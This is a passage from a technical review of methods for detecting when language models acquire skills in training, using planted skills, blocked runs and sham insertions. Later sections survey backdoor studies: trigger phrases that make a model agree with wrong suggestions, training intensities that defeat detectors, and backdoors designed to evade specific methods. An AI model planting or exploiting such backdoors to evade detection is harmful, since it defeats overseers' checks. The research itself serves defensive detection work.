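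Wang and colleagues found a simpler pattern within a single run: an S-shaped curve fitted the loss on most tokens well. Their method fits one curve per token, so it picks out the largest drop and may miss smaller ones. They also found that the drops have similar shapes once aligned, so the slope of the total loss mainly reflects how many tokens the model is learning at that moment. A planted skill should then appear as a cluster of tokens with the same learning time, which may be easier to find than a dip in the average loss.

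Grouping tokens by their loss curves fails, however, when one token depends on several skills or when the model learns two skills at about the same time. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) for these cases. It splits each token's loss curve into parts according to which parameter movements caused each change.

POLCA first chooses directions of parameter movement. At regular intervals during training, it finds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. Each new direction must be at right angles to the earlier ones. The model often swings back and forth along these directions, so POLCA discards those along which the average loss rises over the whole run.

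It then divides up the loss changes. For a token *x*, a direction *b* and two consecutive measurements, the share of the change that belongs to *b* is approximately

(slope of *x*'s loss along *b*) × (distance the parameters moved along *b*),

plus a small correction for curvature. If the loss on a token falls by 0.5 nats per unit of movement and the parameters move 0.1 units, this direction accounts for a fall of 0.05 nats. Adding up these amounts from the start of training gives one curve per token and direction. The curves don't add up to the token's whole loss, because a few dozen directions cover only a tiny part of what millions of parameters can do.

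The last step is to cluster the curves separately for each direction. POLCA leaves out tokens whose loss rises along that direction, then uses a standard algorithm to group the remaining curves by shape and set outliers aside. A token can belong to different clusters in different directions, which is appropriate if it depends on two skills.

### The addition experiment

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a task where they knew what the model had to learn. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on the 5,000 digits of 1,250 answers. The skills included producing the digit in each of the four answer positions and carrying. In 358 + 271 = 629, for example, the 6 requires a carry from the tens column.

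Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit positions, which the model learned at clearly different times. It did not recover carrying. In the best cluster, 51.4% of the digits needed a carry, compared with about 47% of all tens and hundreds digits when the numbers are random. POLCA found a cluster in which 97.3% of the digits needed a carry.

They also counted clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning that the greatest acceleration came, on average, after step 1,000, by which time the total loss had levelled off.

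| Curves used for clustering | Digits needing a carry in the purest cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss divided among individual parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss divided along random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Random directions isolated carries nearly as well as POLCA, although their purest cluster contained fewer of them. Most of the gain on carrying therefore comes from dividing up the loss rather than from the choice of directions. That choice matters much more for the number of late breakthroughs, but this number is harder to interpret because a curve that merely fluctuates late in training could count as a breakthrough, and such fluctuations are most likely along steep directions.

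The comparison also favours POLCA because its 97.3% is the highest score among all the clusters in up to 50 directions, whereas the ordinary loss curves were clustered only once. Still, a cluster of at least 150 digits can't be that pure by chance, and the next two clusters scored 94.6% and 90.3%. But Kangaslahti and colleagues needed the carry labels to know which cluster to look at. Without them, a researcher would have had a long list of clusters and no indication of which ones mattered.

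They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia, with no planted skills. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, based on the parts of speech of the token and the three before it. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases, such as items in a list. Clusters of ordinary loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

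These groups look sensible, but Wikipedia text has no known correct grouping to check them against. Some parts of speech are so common that a few clusters could fit a simple description by chance, and the team refined the final labels by hand. A planted skill would allow a better test because its tokens are known. They should fall into one cluster, with a breakthrough near the step where the model acquires the skill.

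Michaud and colleagues similarly tested their own method on a task with a known answer. The method groups tokens by how similar their gradients are in a trained model, and they used it to estimate the exponent at which cluster sizes fall with rank. On sparse parity, where the true exponent was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. For language, they expected −1.08 and measured −1.24. Because the method can evidently be off by 0.3, the language result neither confirms nor contradicts their theory.

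Dilution is a problem for POLCA as well. In the Wikipedia experiment, a cluster had to contain at least 300 of the 12,600 tokens, but a planted skill that affected 0.09% of them would affect only about 11. Reaching 300 would take a sample of about 333,000 tokens, and POLCA needs gradient information for every token at every measurement. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured every 200 steps on Wikipedia and much more often for addition (the paper gives both 5 and 20 steps). They name this frequency and the computation needed to find the directions as the main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models. POLCA also uses the whole run to choose its directions and cluster its curves, so in this form it can date a transition afterwards but can't warn of one in advance.

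### Three levels of help

A detector's success means little unless the experimenter also reports what information it had. For the planted skill with a dose of 0.09% and an improvement of 2 nats, the task ranges from nearly impossible to trivial:

| What the detector receives | What it has to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss only | A drop of 0.0018 nats | The noise at each step is about nine times as large |
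| Loss on each example, without labels | A small group of tokens that improve together by 2 nats | The drop is large, but the group is unknown |
| Loss on a test set made for the planted skill | A drop of 2 nats in one curve | Almost none |

With 1,000 test tokens whose losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average test loss has a standard error of about 0.1 nats, a twentieth of the drop that occurs when the model learns the skill. Finding the jump in that curve is the same as measuring the acquisition step, which the experimenter has to do anyway. The result may show that the detector dates a known transition correctly, but it is very little evidence that the detector could discover an unknown one, because nobody can write a test set for a skill they haven't thought of.

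The same distinction applies to detectors that read weights or activations. Experimenters use their knowledge of what was planted if they record activations on prompts that contain a planted trigger, but not if they record them on ordinary text. Kutsyk and Zieliński's tool also relied on such knowledge, because it starts from the planted fine-tuning data.

An experimenter can also help the detector without noticing. Adding 300 planted tokens to a sample of 12,600, so that they can form a cluster, raises their share from 0.09% to 2.4%. Running an unlabelled method and then using the labels to pick the best cluster supplies part of the answer the method was meant to find. To avoid this, the experimenter has to fix the detector's list of groups and dates before anyone looks at the labels, and then count every entry, including the false alarms.

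## Runs that cannot learn the skill, and how to score a detector

A planted run tests only whether a detector flags a transition, so a detector that raised alarms constantly would pass. To count false alarms, the experimenter also needs blocked runs, in which the model cannot learn the skill, and scoring rules fixed before anyone applies the detector.

### Why successes are not enough

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) tested a detector on grokking, in which a model fits its training examples early but learns to answer new ones only much later. The detector fits a linear model to the recent history of the probabilities the model gives to correct answers. It raises an alarm when the fit's error rises far above the run's own baseline. The test used 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

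| Alarm rule | Alarms in grokking runs | Alarms in other runs | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times the baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Error above 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Error above 20 times the baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The first rule scores best on the five grokking runs alone because it found every transition and gave the longest warning, but 11 of its 16 alarms were false. A lower threshold triggers alarms earlier in every run, which lengthens the lead time whether or not the detector has picked up anything relevant.

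Random alarms can have long lead times. If a model acquires a skill at step 14,000 of a 20,000-step run, an alarm at a random step has a 70% chance of coming before that, with an average lead of 7,000 steps when it does. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) therefore use random alarms as a baseline in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. They study a different kind of onset, the token at which a model's answer falls into an endless loop, but their procedure would also work for training runs. They set each detector's threshold so that it raises alarms on at most a fixed share of healthy answers, then compare its warnings with those of random alarms held to the same limit. None of the six simple detectors they tried as baselines warned much more often than chance.

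*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that in all 18 cases, three hard tasks at each of six model sizes, a measure called RankMe collapsed to its lowest point before the model acquired the task. This result is hard to interpret because a collapse early in training would precede anything the model learned late, even if the two were unrelated. Runs in which the model could not learn the hard tasks would show whether the collapse happens anyway.

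Choosing runs because they contain a transition can also create a false signal. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so nothing was pushing them towards collapse. Of 1,000 populations, 266 died out by chance. Two popular warning signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation, were more common just before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A population that dies out by chance must first drift far from its normal size, and this drift looks like a warning. Boettiger and Hastings point out that replicated experiments avoid the problem if researchers analyse every run, including those without a transition.

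### Hits, misses and false alarms

For a run with one transition, *CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) scores only the first alarm. The alarm is a hit if it falls within a tolerance window, from Δ₁ steps before the true change to Δ₂ steps after it, and a false alarm if it comes earlier. A later alarm, or none at all, is a miss. The timing error is the alarm step minus the acquisition step, and a negative error within the window is a lead time.

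In the hypothetical copying run with an insertion step of 10,000 and an acquisition step of 14,000, suppose the experimenter allows 2,000 steps before acquisition and 500 after.

| First alarm | Timing error | Result | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10,050 | −3,950 | False alarm | None |
| Step 13,200 | −800 | Hit | 800 steps |
| Step 14,300 | +300 | Hit | None |
| Step 17,000 | +3,000 | Miss | None |
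| Never | Undefined | Miss | None |

Scoring only the first alarm works badly when the model is also learning from a natural mixture, because a correct alarm for some natural transition would use up the detector's only chance. The experimenter can instead score every alarm after the insertion step, setting aside those that also appear at about the same step in the twin run. Van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, describe the usual precaution of counting only one alarm as a hit for each transition, so that a detector can't improve its score by raising several in the same window. They report precision, the share of alarms that are hits, and recall, the share of transitions found. A detector that raises five alarms in a run and hits the run's one transition has a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%.

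A wide tolerance window makes hits by luck more likely. If a detector raises *k* alarms at random in a run of *T* steps, the chance that at least one falls in a window of *w* steps is

1 − (1 − *w*/*T*)*ᵏ*.

For five alarms in 100,000 steps, this is 12% with a window of 2,500 steps and 41% with a window of 10,000. The window should therefore be only wide enough to cover the uncertainty in the acquisition step and the intended length of warning, and it should never start before the insertion step.

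A window that is too strict can make useful warnings look like errors. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for broad misbehaviour that develops while a model trains on a narrow task. Its main score counts an alarm as false if the rate of misbehaviour is still below 6% at that checkpoint, even if the rate passes 6% soon afterwards. Five alarms counted as false were early warnings of this kind. Overall, the monitor detected the change well but rarely gave advance notice. Among the 24 runs in which both the alarm and the misbehaviour occurred, 4 alarms came early, 16 at the same checkpoint and 4 late, with a mean lead time of 0.4 steps.

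### What checkpoint spacing does to the lead time

The true lead time can be shorter than the measured one by up to a full interval between checkpoints. Suppose checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a detector raises an alarm at step 13,000, and the skill is first seen at step 14,000. The measured lead time is 1,000 steps, but the model could have acquired the skill just after step 13,000, which would make the true lead time close to zero.

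Public checkpoints can be very far apart. Howe found a previous-token head in an OLMo 2 model after 1 billion training tokens, when the model could not yet copy. The model could copy by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion tokens. The head came first, but its lead could be anything up to 20 billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that a spectral measure was elevated "at or before" the formation of several types of attention head in three models, and that the size of the lead depends on the spacing of the checkpoints.

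Even fairly dense checkpoints leave some error. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, wider spacing between checkpoints could move the estimated low point of the collapse by a few hundred steps. The public Pythia checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 were too far apart to track how induction heads formed, so *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained its own small model and saved checkpoints more often.

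### Ways to block a skill

The simplest negative control is a run that happened not to learn. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) uses every run that failed to grok within its training budget as a control. Some of these models might have grokked with more training, in which case an alarm would have been correct but early. Howe calls such runs budget-censored and keeps them separate from runs in which the skill can't form.

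An experimenter can block a skill by removing a necessary pattern from the data, removing a necessary part from the model, or, as HAPAX does for copying, removing the relevant tokens from the loss. Each method also has side effects. For example, a one-layer model can't easily form induction heads, but it also learns other things differently from a two-layer model, so a detector might find no transition for reasons unrelated to induction.

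A proof supports using a one-layer model to block the skill, but it applies only to long sequences. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that the number of attention heads, times the embedding width, times the bits of precision, must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. This is because, to continue any possible pattern, a single layer has to compress the whole earlier sequence into the output of its heads, which can carry only a limited number of bits. One head of width 256 with 16-bit numbers gives a product of 4,096, so the proof doesn't rule out induction on sequences of a few hundred tokens. An experimenter still has to test whether a one-layer model fails to learn the skill.

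Blocked runs can also be too easy to tell from successful ones. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), the control runs stayed so close to their starting point on the measured quantities that they were indistinguishable from untrained models. A detector can separate such runs from successful ones just by measuring whether training has changed the model much.

Runs that fall just short of learning the skill are harder cases for a detector. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied how often tokens recur in the data and how reliably the same token follows them. A fairly sharp boundary separated the combinations that produced induction heads from those that did not. A run just short of that boundary has repetition in its data but forms no induction head, so it is a better test of the detector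 than a run with no repetition.

### Forecasting when a model will learn to copy

Howe's experiments are the most thorough use of blocked runs so far. Thirty two-layer models learned induction from an artificial language in which each token determines the probabilities of the next. Earlier passages in the language recur at varying distances. Another 15 runs were blocked from learning induction, ten by removing the repetition from the language and five by using models with only one layer. In Howe's first design, the distances between repeats allowed a shortcut based on position, so a model could have predicted the repeats without induction.

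The detector raised an alarm when the previous-token score of a first-layer head reached 0.10. It did so before acquisition in all 30 runs that learned the skill. Howe also compared the order of the alarms with the order of acquisition to see whether the detector predicted which models would learn first. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.977.

| Rule | Rank correlation with acquisition step | Median lead time |
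|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head reaches its threshold | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below a threshold chosen with hindsight | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The loss rule had the same correlation but gave almost no warning, and in at least one run it raised its alarm 25 steps late. A rule that detected each transition as it happened would have a perfect rank correlation and no lead time. Howe had planned to compare the rules by correlation alone, but concluded from this result that researchers should always report both correlation and lead time.

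Slight early improvements in copying did not predict the timing (rank correlation −0.03). Aoyama and Wilcox's formula, which predicts when induction heads form based on the statistics of the data and settings such as batch size, could not help either, because it predicts the same time for all 30 runs.

None of the 15 blocked runs set off an alarm. In the runs without repetition, the highest previous-token score was 0.061, well below the threshold. In the one-layer models, no head had an induction score above 0.014, so these models did not learn the skill in practice, whether or not the proof rules it out.

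In the original runs, models acquired the skill between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, so Howe forecast the same range for new models. Howe published this rule before training the new models and scored it once on each new set.

| Blind test | What changed | Acquisition within forecast range | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
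| Second | New table of token probabilities | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

These are much stronger results than a good fit to existing runs, but neither change affected the speed of learning much. When Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, the gap between alarm and acquisition more than doubled, and the fixed range no longer worked. The ratio between the two dates was more stable. Over 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way from the start of training to acquisition, which gives the multiplicative rule

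acquisition step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step.

For a third blind test, at a new learning rate, Howe forecast a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. All five runs fell within that range.

The new multiplicative rule works in more settings than the fixed rule but is less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed rule gives a range of 6,325 to 6,625, while the multiplicative rule gives 6,105 to 7,480. The second range is 1,375 steps wide, and the acquisition steps of all 30 original runs spanned only 1,750. In a familiar training set-up, the multiplicative range is therefore not much more informative than the acquisition steps of earlier runs. It is most useful in a new set-up, where no earlier acquisition steps are available.

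For a skill planted partway through training, the rule could also be applied to steps counted from the start of training or from insertion. The two counts were the same in Howe's data because repetition was present from the first step. If the skill is inserted at step 10,000 and the alarm comes at step 13,000, the predicted acquisition step is 15,470 when counting from the start of training and 13,570 when counting from insertion. Experiments with several insertion steps could show which count is right.

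### A language that sets a trap

The previous-token rule raised no false alarms in the original language partly because the current token there contains all the information needed to predict the next one, so a head that attends to the previous token is useless unless something repeats. Howe had expected the head to form in the blocked runs anyway, but it did not.

To test the rule more severely, Howe built a trap language in which the previous token also affects the probabilities of the next, so a previous-token head improves prediction even if nothing repeats. Howe needed several attempts to get this right. In one version, the extra pattern was too hard to learn, so the head had no use. In another, the models had so much else to learn that they did not acquire induction within the training budget.

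In ten blocked runs with the final version, the previous-token rule raised a false alarm every time, between steps 650 and 4,400, because the head had formed for another purpose. Howe's alternative, also fixed in advance, combines this rule with a behavioural signal. The model must also show some early improvement at copying at the same evaluation. The combined rule raised no alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that learned induction, it put the acquisition steps in exactly the right order, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. The behavioural signal alone was unreliable, briefly giving a false alarm in two of those ten runs.

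Natural text probably resembles the trap language more than the original one, because the previous word often helps predict the next even when nothing repeats. A detector that relied on the head alone could therefore raise many false alarms in ordinary pretraining. The combined rule might avoid them, but to use it the experimenter must know which mechanism the skill needs and how to test for it.

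### A probe that detected the intervention

Before studying language models, Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 runs. Many of these included an intervention that shifted the time at which the model generalised, such as holding the overall size of the weights fixed. One forecaster, a label-free probe, used the spectrum of the model's internal representations and no information about the correct answers. In initial tests it gave a lead time of 34,200 steps.

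The probe failed when Howe tested it on new runs. It raised false alarms in runs that could not generalise, and inspecting individual runs showed that it was mostly responding to the intervention. In the earlier runs, interventions and learning had coincided often enough that detecting the intervention looked like detecting learning. Planting a skill carries the same risk, because inserting data is also an intervention.

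In another set of grokking runs, some models formed the right internal structure but could not generalise. These runs showed stronger signs of progress than the successful runs did before generalising, and no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

Avoiding false alarms also conflicted with coping with new conditions. On ordinary runs, one forecaster that combined several signals gave 10,400 steps of warning with no false alarms. It gave much less warning on runs with interventions, because it had avoided false alarms by tracking the size of the weights, which the interventions changed. A detector calibrated on one training set-up therefore needs to be recalibrated on new blocked runs whenever the set-up changes.

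### How much zero false alarms is worth

A detector that raises no alarms in a few blocked runs may still have a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no alarms in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this to find the highest rate of side effects compatible with a small trial in which no patient had any. At 95% confidence, the limit is

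*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Blocked runs, none with an alarm | Highest false-alarm rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Howe's ten blocked runs without repetition are thus compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. The suitable rule raised no alarms in any of the study's 33 blocked runs, which lowers the limit to about 9%. This is good evidence for so small a field, but it would take at least 59 runs without an alarm to show that the rule meets the 5% cap Howe set when selecting forecasters.

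The limit also assumes that future runs resemble the ones tested. The 33 runs come from different languages and different kinds of block, so a single rate may not describe them all. This assumption failed for the previous-token rule. The rule raised no alarms in ten runs, which suggested a false-alarm rate of at most 26%, but in the next language, the trap language, it raised a false alarm in every blocked run.

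Blocked runs should be at least as long as the runs the detector is meant for, because false alarms are more likely in longer runs. Khamesi and colleagues describe false alarms by the average time until the first one. A detector that raises false alarms at random, once every 50,000 steps on average, has an 18% chance of raising at least one in a run of 10,000 steps and an 86% chance in a run of 100,000.

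Howe studied one skill, whose mechanism was already known, in two-layer models trained only on artificial languages. In a natural mixture, dilution would make the loss rule even weaker, and other skills would form alongside the planted one. The experiments show that false alarms can be measured and that simple rules fail in ways that only blocked runs reveal. Whether the combined rule would work in a large language model is still unknown.

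### Sham insertions

Blocked runs like Howe's can't show whether a detector reacts to a change of data, because their data never changes. A control run with unrelated text can, and a sham insertion is a closer match to the planted run. In a sham insertion, a second run would receive data that looks the same as the planted data but lacks the pattern to be learned, starting at the same step as the planted run. No published study appears to have tested a stage detector this way, so the design below is a proposal.

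| Planted data | Sham data |
|---|---|
| A random string followed by a copy of itself | A random string followed by a different random string |
| Biographies of invented people | The same biographies, with the attributes reassigned at random at every exposure |
| Sequences from a Markov chain | The same symbols in shuffled order |
| A trigger followed by its response | The same triggers and responses in separate documents |

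The model can still learn things from the sham data, such as its format and how often each symbol occurs. This is intentional, because the planted run teaches these things too and a detector should not get credit for noticing them. The experimenter has to generate new sham text for each exposure so that the model can't memorise it. If the skill is copying, the natural mixture would still teach it, so the sham run would test only for the detector's reactions to the inserted data unless the experimenter also blocked natural copying.

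Fine-tuning studies already use similar controls. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), only the labels differ between the control and real data, while the prompts, vocabulary, order and number of updates stay the same. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) pairs tasks with the wrong content and keeps the training objective and budget the same, although text length and word frequencies do not match exactly.

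In the closest pretraining precedent, Speck and Shepard inserted one passage of either prose or random characters. They matched their two prose passages to within 0.14% by how much each changed the gradient of the whole batch. The random characters changed the gradient by about 10% more and raised the batch's loss by 0.0011 nats at the insertion step, before the model had been updated on them. Neither prose passage had a detectable effect on the loss. A detector that uses the loss could respond to this difference even though the model had learned nothing.

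Later in training, the distance between the run's weights and its twin's was the same to within 2%, whichever passage the run contained. A detector based on that distance would therefore raise the same alarm for prose and for random characters, and testing it on a sham insertion would reveal this flaw.

An experimenter could match planted and sham data by comparing their effects on the gradient at the last checkpoint before insertion. The match would hold only at first, because as the model learns the skill, the planted text becomes easier to predict and its gradients shrink, while the sham text stays hard to predict.

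If the detector raises an alarm soon after insertion in both the planted and the sham run, it is reacting to the new data. If it also raises an alarm at the same step in the twin, that suggests a natural transition. Ideally, it raises an alarm only in the planted run, close to the formation or acquisition step.

One sham run is not enough, for the same reason that one blocked run is not enough. The 26% limit also assumes ten independent runs. The experimenter should therefore start planted and sham runs in pairs from the checkpoints of several seeds, so that each planted run has a sham run with the same history.

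## Are planted skills too easy to detect?

A detector can find a planted skill for reasons unrelated to learning. The planted text may contain odd tokens or arrive all at once, and the detector's designer may know what to look for. Separability is how easily someone can distinguish planted data, or its trace in the model, from everything else the model is learning. It has at least five sources, which an experimenter can check separately.

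| Source of separability | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual tokens | A trigger made of symbols that hardly occur elsewhere | Compare the model's loss on planted and natural text just before insertion |
| Sudden change of data | All the planted text starts at the same step | Apply the detector to a sham insertion |
| Narrow topic | Thousands of documents about one invented company | Measure how similar the planted documents are to each other |
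| Separate mechanism | A response that natural text never calls for | Compare the attention heads used for the planted skill and for similar natural ones |
| Test known in advance | A detector that reads activations on prompts with the trigger | Fix the detector and its inputs before choosing the plant |

### Unusual tokens

The copying task shows how much the choice of tokens can matter. Suppose that strings followed by their copies make up 0.09% of the training tokens, and that the model can't copy at first but later copies perfectly. If the strings are random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can predict the original strings with an average loss below ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. If they are natural text instead, the loss might be 2.6 nats.

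| Planted text | Rise in average loss when the data arrives | Fall when the model learns to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, repeated | at least 0.0074 nats | about 0.0049 nats |
| Ordinary sentences, repeated | about 0 | about 0.0012 nats |

With random strings, the loss rises more when the data arrives than it falls when the model learns the task. Using ordinary sentences instead removes the rise, but it also shrinks the fall to about a quarter of its size, and the model may already have learned to copy such sentences from natural text.

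Unusual tokens also make training data easier to recognise afterwards. In their memorisation experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk added canaries, marker strings that help reveal whether a model was trained on a text, to groups of 4,000 everyday dialogues. Each canary consisted of rare tokens, tokens to which the unmodified model assigned very low probability, or random tokens. Rare tokens made it easiest to tell the training dialogues from unseen ones, followed by low-probability tokens and then random ones. Rare tokens gave some signal even when each dialogue appeared only one or four times, while the other two kinds gave a clear signal only at 16 repetitions.

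Rarity may be only part of the explanation. Each rare-token group used a single token for all its dialogues, so that token appeared in training thousands of times even when every dialogue appeared only once.

For texts that appeared once, a watermark of random noise was easier to detect than a rare token, and a loss-based test on dialogues without canaries gave no signal. The watermark test uses the statistic

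*x* = (*g* · *w*) / (*σ*‖*g*‖),

where *w* is the added noise, *σ* its standard deviation and *g* the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the model never trained on this noise, *x* should follow a standard normal distribution. The test therefore requires the exact noise, which only the person who planted it has.

But planted skills don't need such tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk changed 3.7 billion tokens and classify only 250 million of them as unusual. Of those, 209 million are watermarked text, and none are in the invented facts or arithmetic problems.

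### A narrow topic

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that planted behaviour can be too easy to detect. The paper examines 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test detection methods on them. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six had been trained to conceal a word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences.

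The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they computed the average difference in the middle layer's activations *h*:

*δⱼ* = average over all samples of (*hⱼ* in the fine-tuned model − *hⱼ* in the original).

They then used existing tools to translate *δⱼ* into a list of related tokens. For the model with a preference for cats, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model. When the team added a scaled-up *δⱼ* to a model's activations as it generated text, the output was much like its fine-tuning data.

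Finally, they asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. It received either these results or only the models' ordinary answers, and could also send the models a limited number of prompts.

| Evidence | Further prompts allowed | Found the broad subject | Found much of the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

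GPT-5 had no hint about the subject, so advance knowledge of the plant can't explain its success. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Because all the documents share a topic, a model can lower its loss by keeping that topic active all the time. To test this, they replaced only the activations along *δⱼ* with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary text it fell in two of them, which suggests the constant topic had been making their predictions worse. The third gave no clear result because almost any such replacement disrupted it.

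### Mixing in ordinary text

If a shared topic causes the trace, adding unrelated text should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 planted documents with up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Even 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of planted and ordinary documents, GPT-5's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5. One model's trace fell to the baseline with the smallest addition, but that model also became less likely to accept the false facts. Acceptance fell less in the other two models.

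Their mixtures contained at most two ordinary documents for each planted one. Bordt and Pawelczyk's pretraining run had about 1,100 other tokens for every token of the planted reasoning problems. If the trend continues that far, a narrow topic should be much harder to identify from such a run. Concentrating the same problems in 1,000 steps would leave only about 11 other tokens for each planted one, so the trace could be strong again during those steps.

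In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces in the weights instead. They fine-tuned four models on mixtures of harmless examples and examples of complying with harmful requests, then measured how far each model's weights had moved in the direction typical of harmful training. This measure ordered the models almost perfectly by their share of harmful examples (rank correlations of at least 0.986), although it was noisier at the lowest shares. It stayed much lower when the same requests were paired with refusals, so the trace reflected what the models learned to do and not just the topic of the text.

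Bao and colleagues conclude that the share of harmful examples matters more than the number of different ones. But every run in that comparison lasted 100 steps with 16 examples per step, so at a share of 10%, a model trained on harmful examples about 160 times whether there were 5 different ones or 20. The experiment separates the effect of the share from that of the number of different examples, but not from that of the number of exposures.

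Minder and colleagues' mixing experiment comes closer to doing that, because it kept the planted documents the same while reducing their share. The trace weakened as the share fell. Souly and colleagues found that learning a backdoor depended mainly on the number of planted documents, not on their share. An experimenter may therefore be able to make a plant less conspicuous by spreading the same documents through a larger amount of natural text. However, this can also weaken the learning, as it did in the model that became less likely to accept the false facts.

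### Detectors that work only on typical backdoors

Training a model more heavily on a planted skill doesn't always make the skill easier to detect. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in text classifiers at three levels of training intensity.

| Intensity | Share of planted examples | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
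| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

One study tested three detectors on two datasets with three kinds of trigger, which gives 18 combinations. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. One detector's accuracy on backdoored hate-speech classifiers fell from 100% to 0% when the training intensity changed.

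Two of the detectors search for the trigger by following the slope of the loss. In one closely examined case, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training, versus 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could reach the trigger without identifying it. After aggressive training, the loss around the trigger gave almost no indication of which way to search. The third detector had learned from models trained with typical settings, and aggressive training changed the weights far more than those settings do.

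A single planted run can therefore make a detector look much better or worse than it is. Testing several doses can show where the detector stops working, though a detector that works at one dose may still fail at a higher one.

### Traces that are not the mechanism

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered parts of trigger phrases from small language models without running the suspect models. One such phrase, "Quartz ledger:", made a model agree with a user's wrong suggestion. The method scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuning changes in the early layers act on it. The raw scores were nearly useless, because even two unrelated harmless fine-tuned models had scores that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each score with those from several harmless models:

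*z* = (score in the suspect model − mean in harmless models) / standard deviation in harmless models.

The highest-ranked token then belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two model families. But when Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method had found a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism that produces the response. During training, such a trace could appear long before or after the mechanism forms.

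In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger just as highly in the control, so it had detected that the model learned to recognise the phrase, whether or not the phrase did anything. Without this control, which resembles a sham insertion, the result would have looked like a successful detection of the backdoor.

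They also point out that the developers of earlier methods for comparing two models each used their own model organisms and metric, so nobody could tell which method was best. In a common test on backdoored versions of one 4-billion-parameter model, the best method ranked a word describing the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But computing this score requires knowing that word in advance, so Petrowitsch and colleagues call it a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector. Both studies also found that backdoors could be designed to evade a particular method.

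### Why planted skills are still useful

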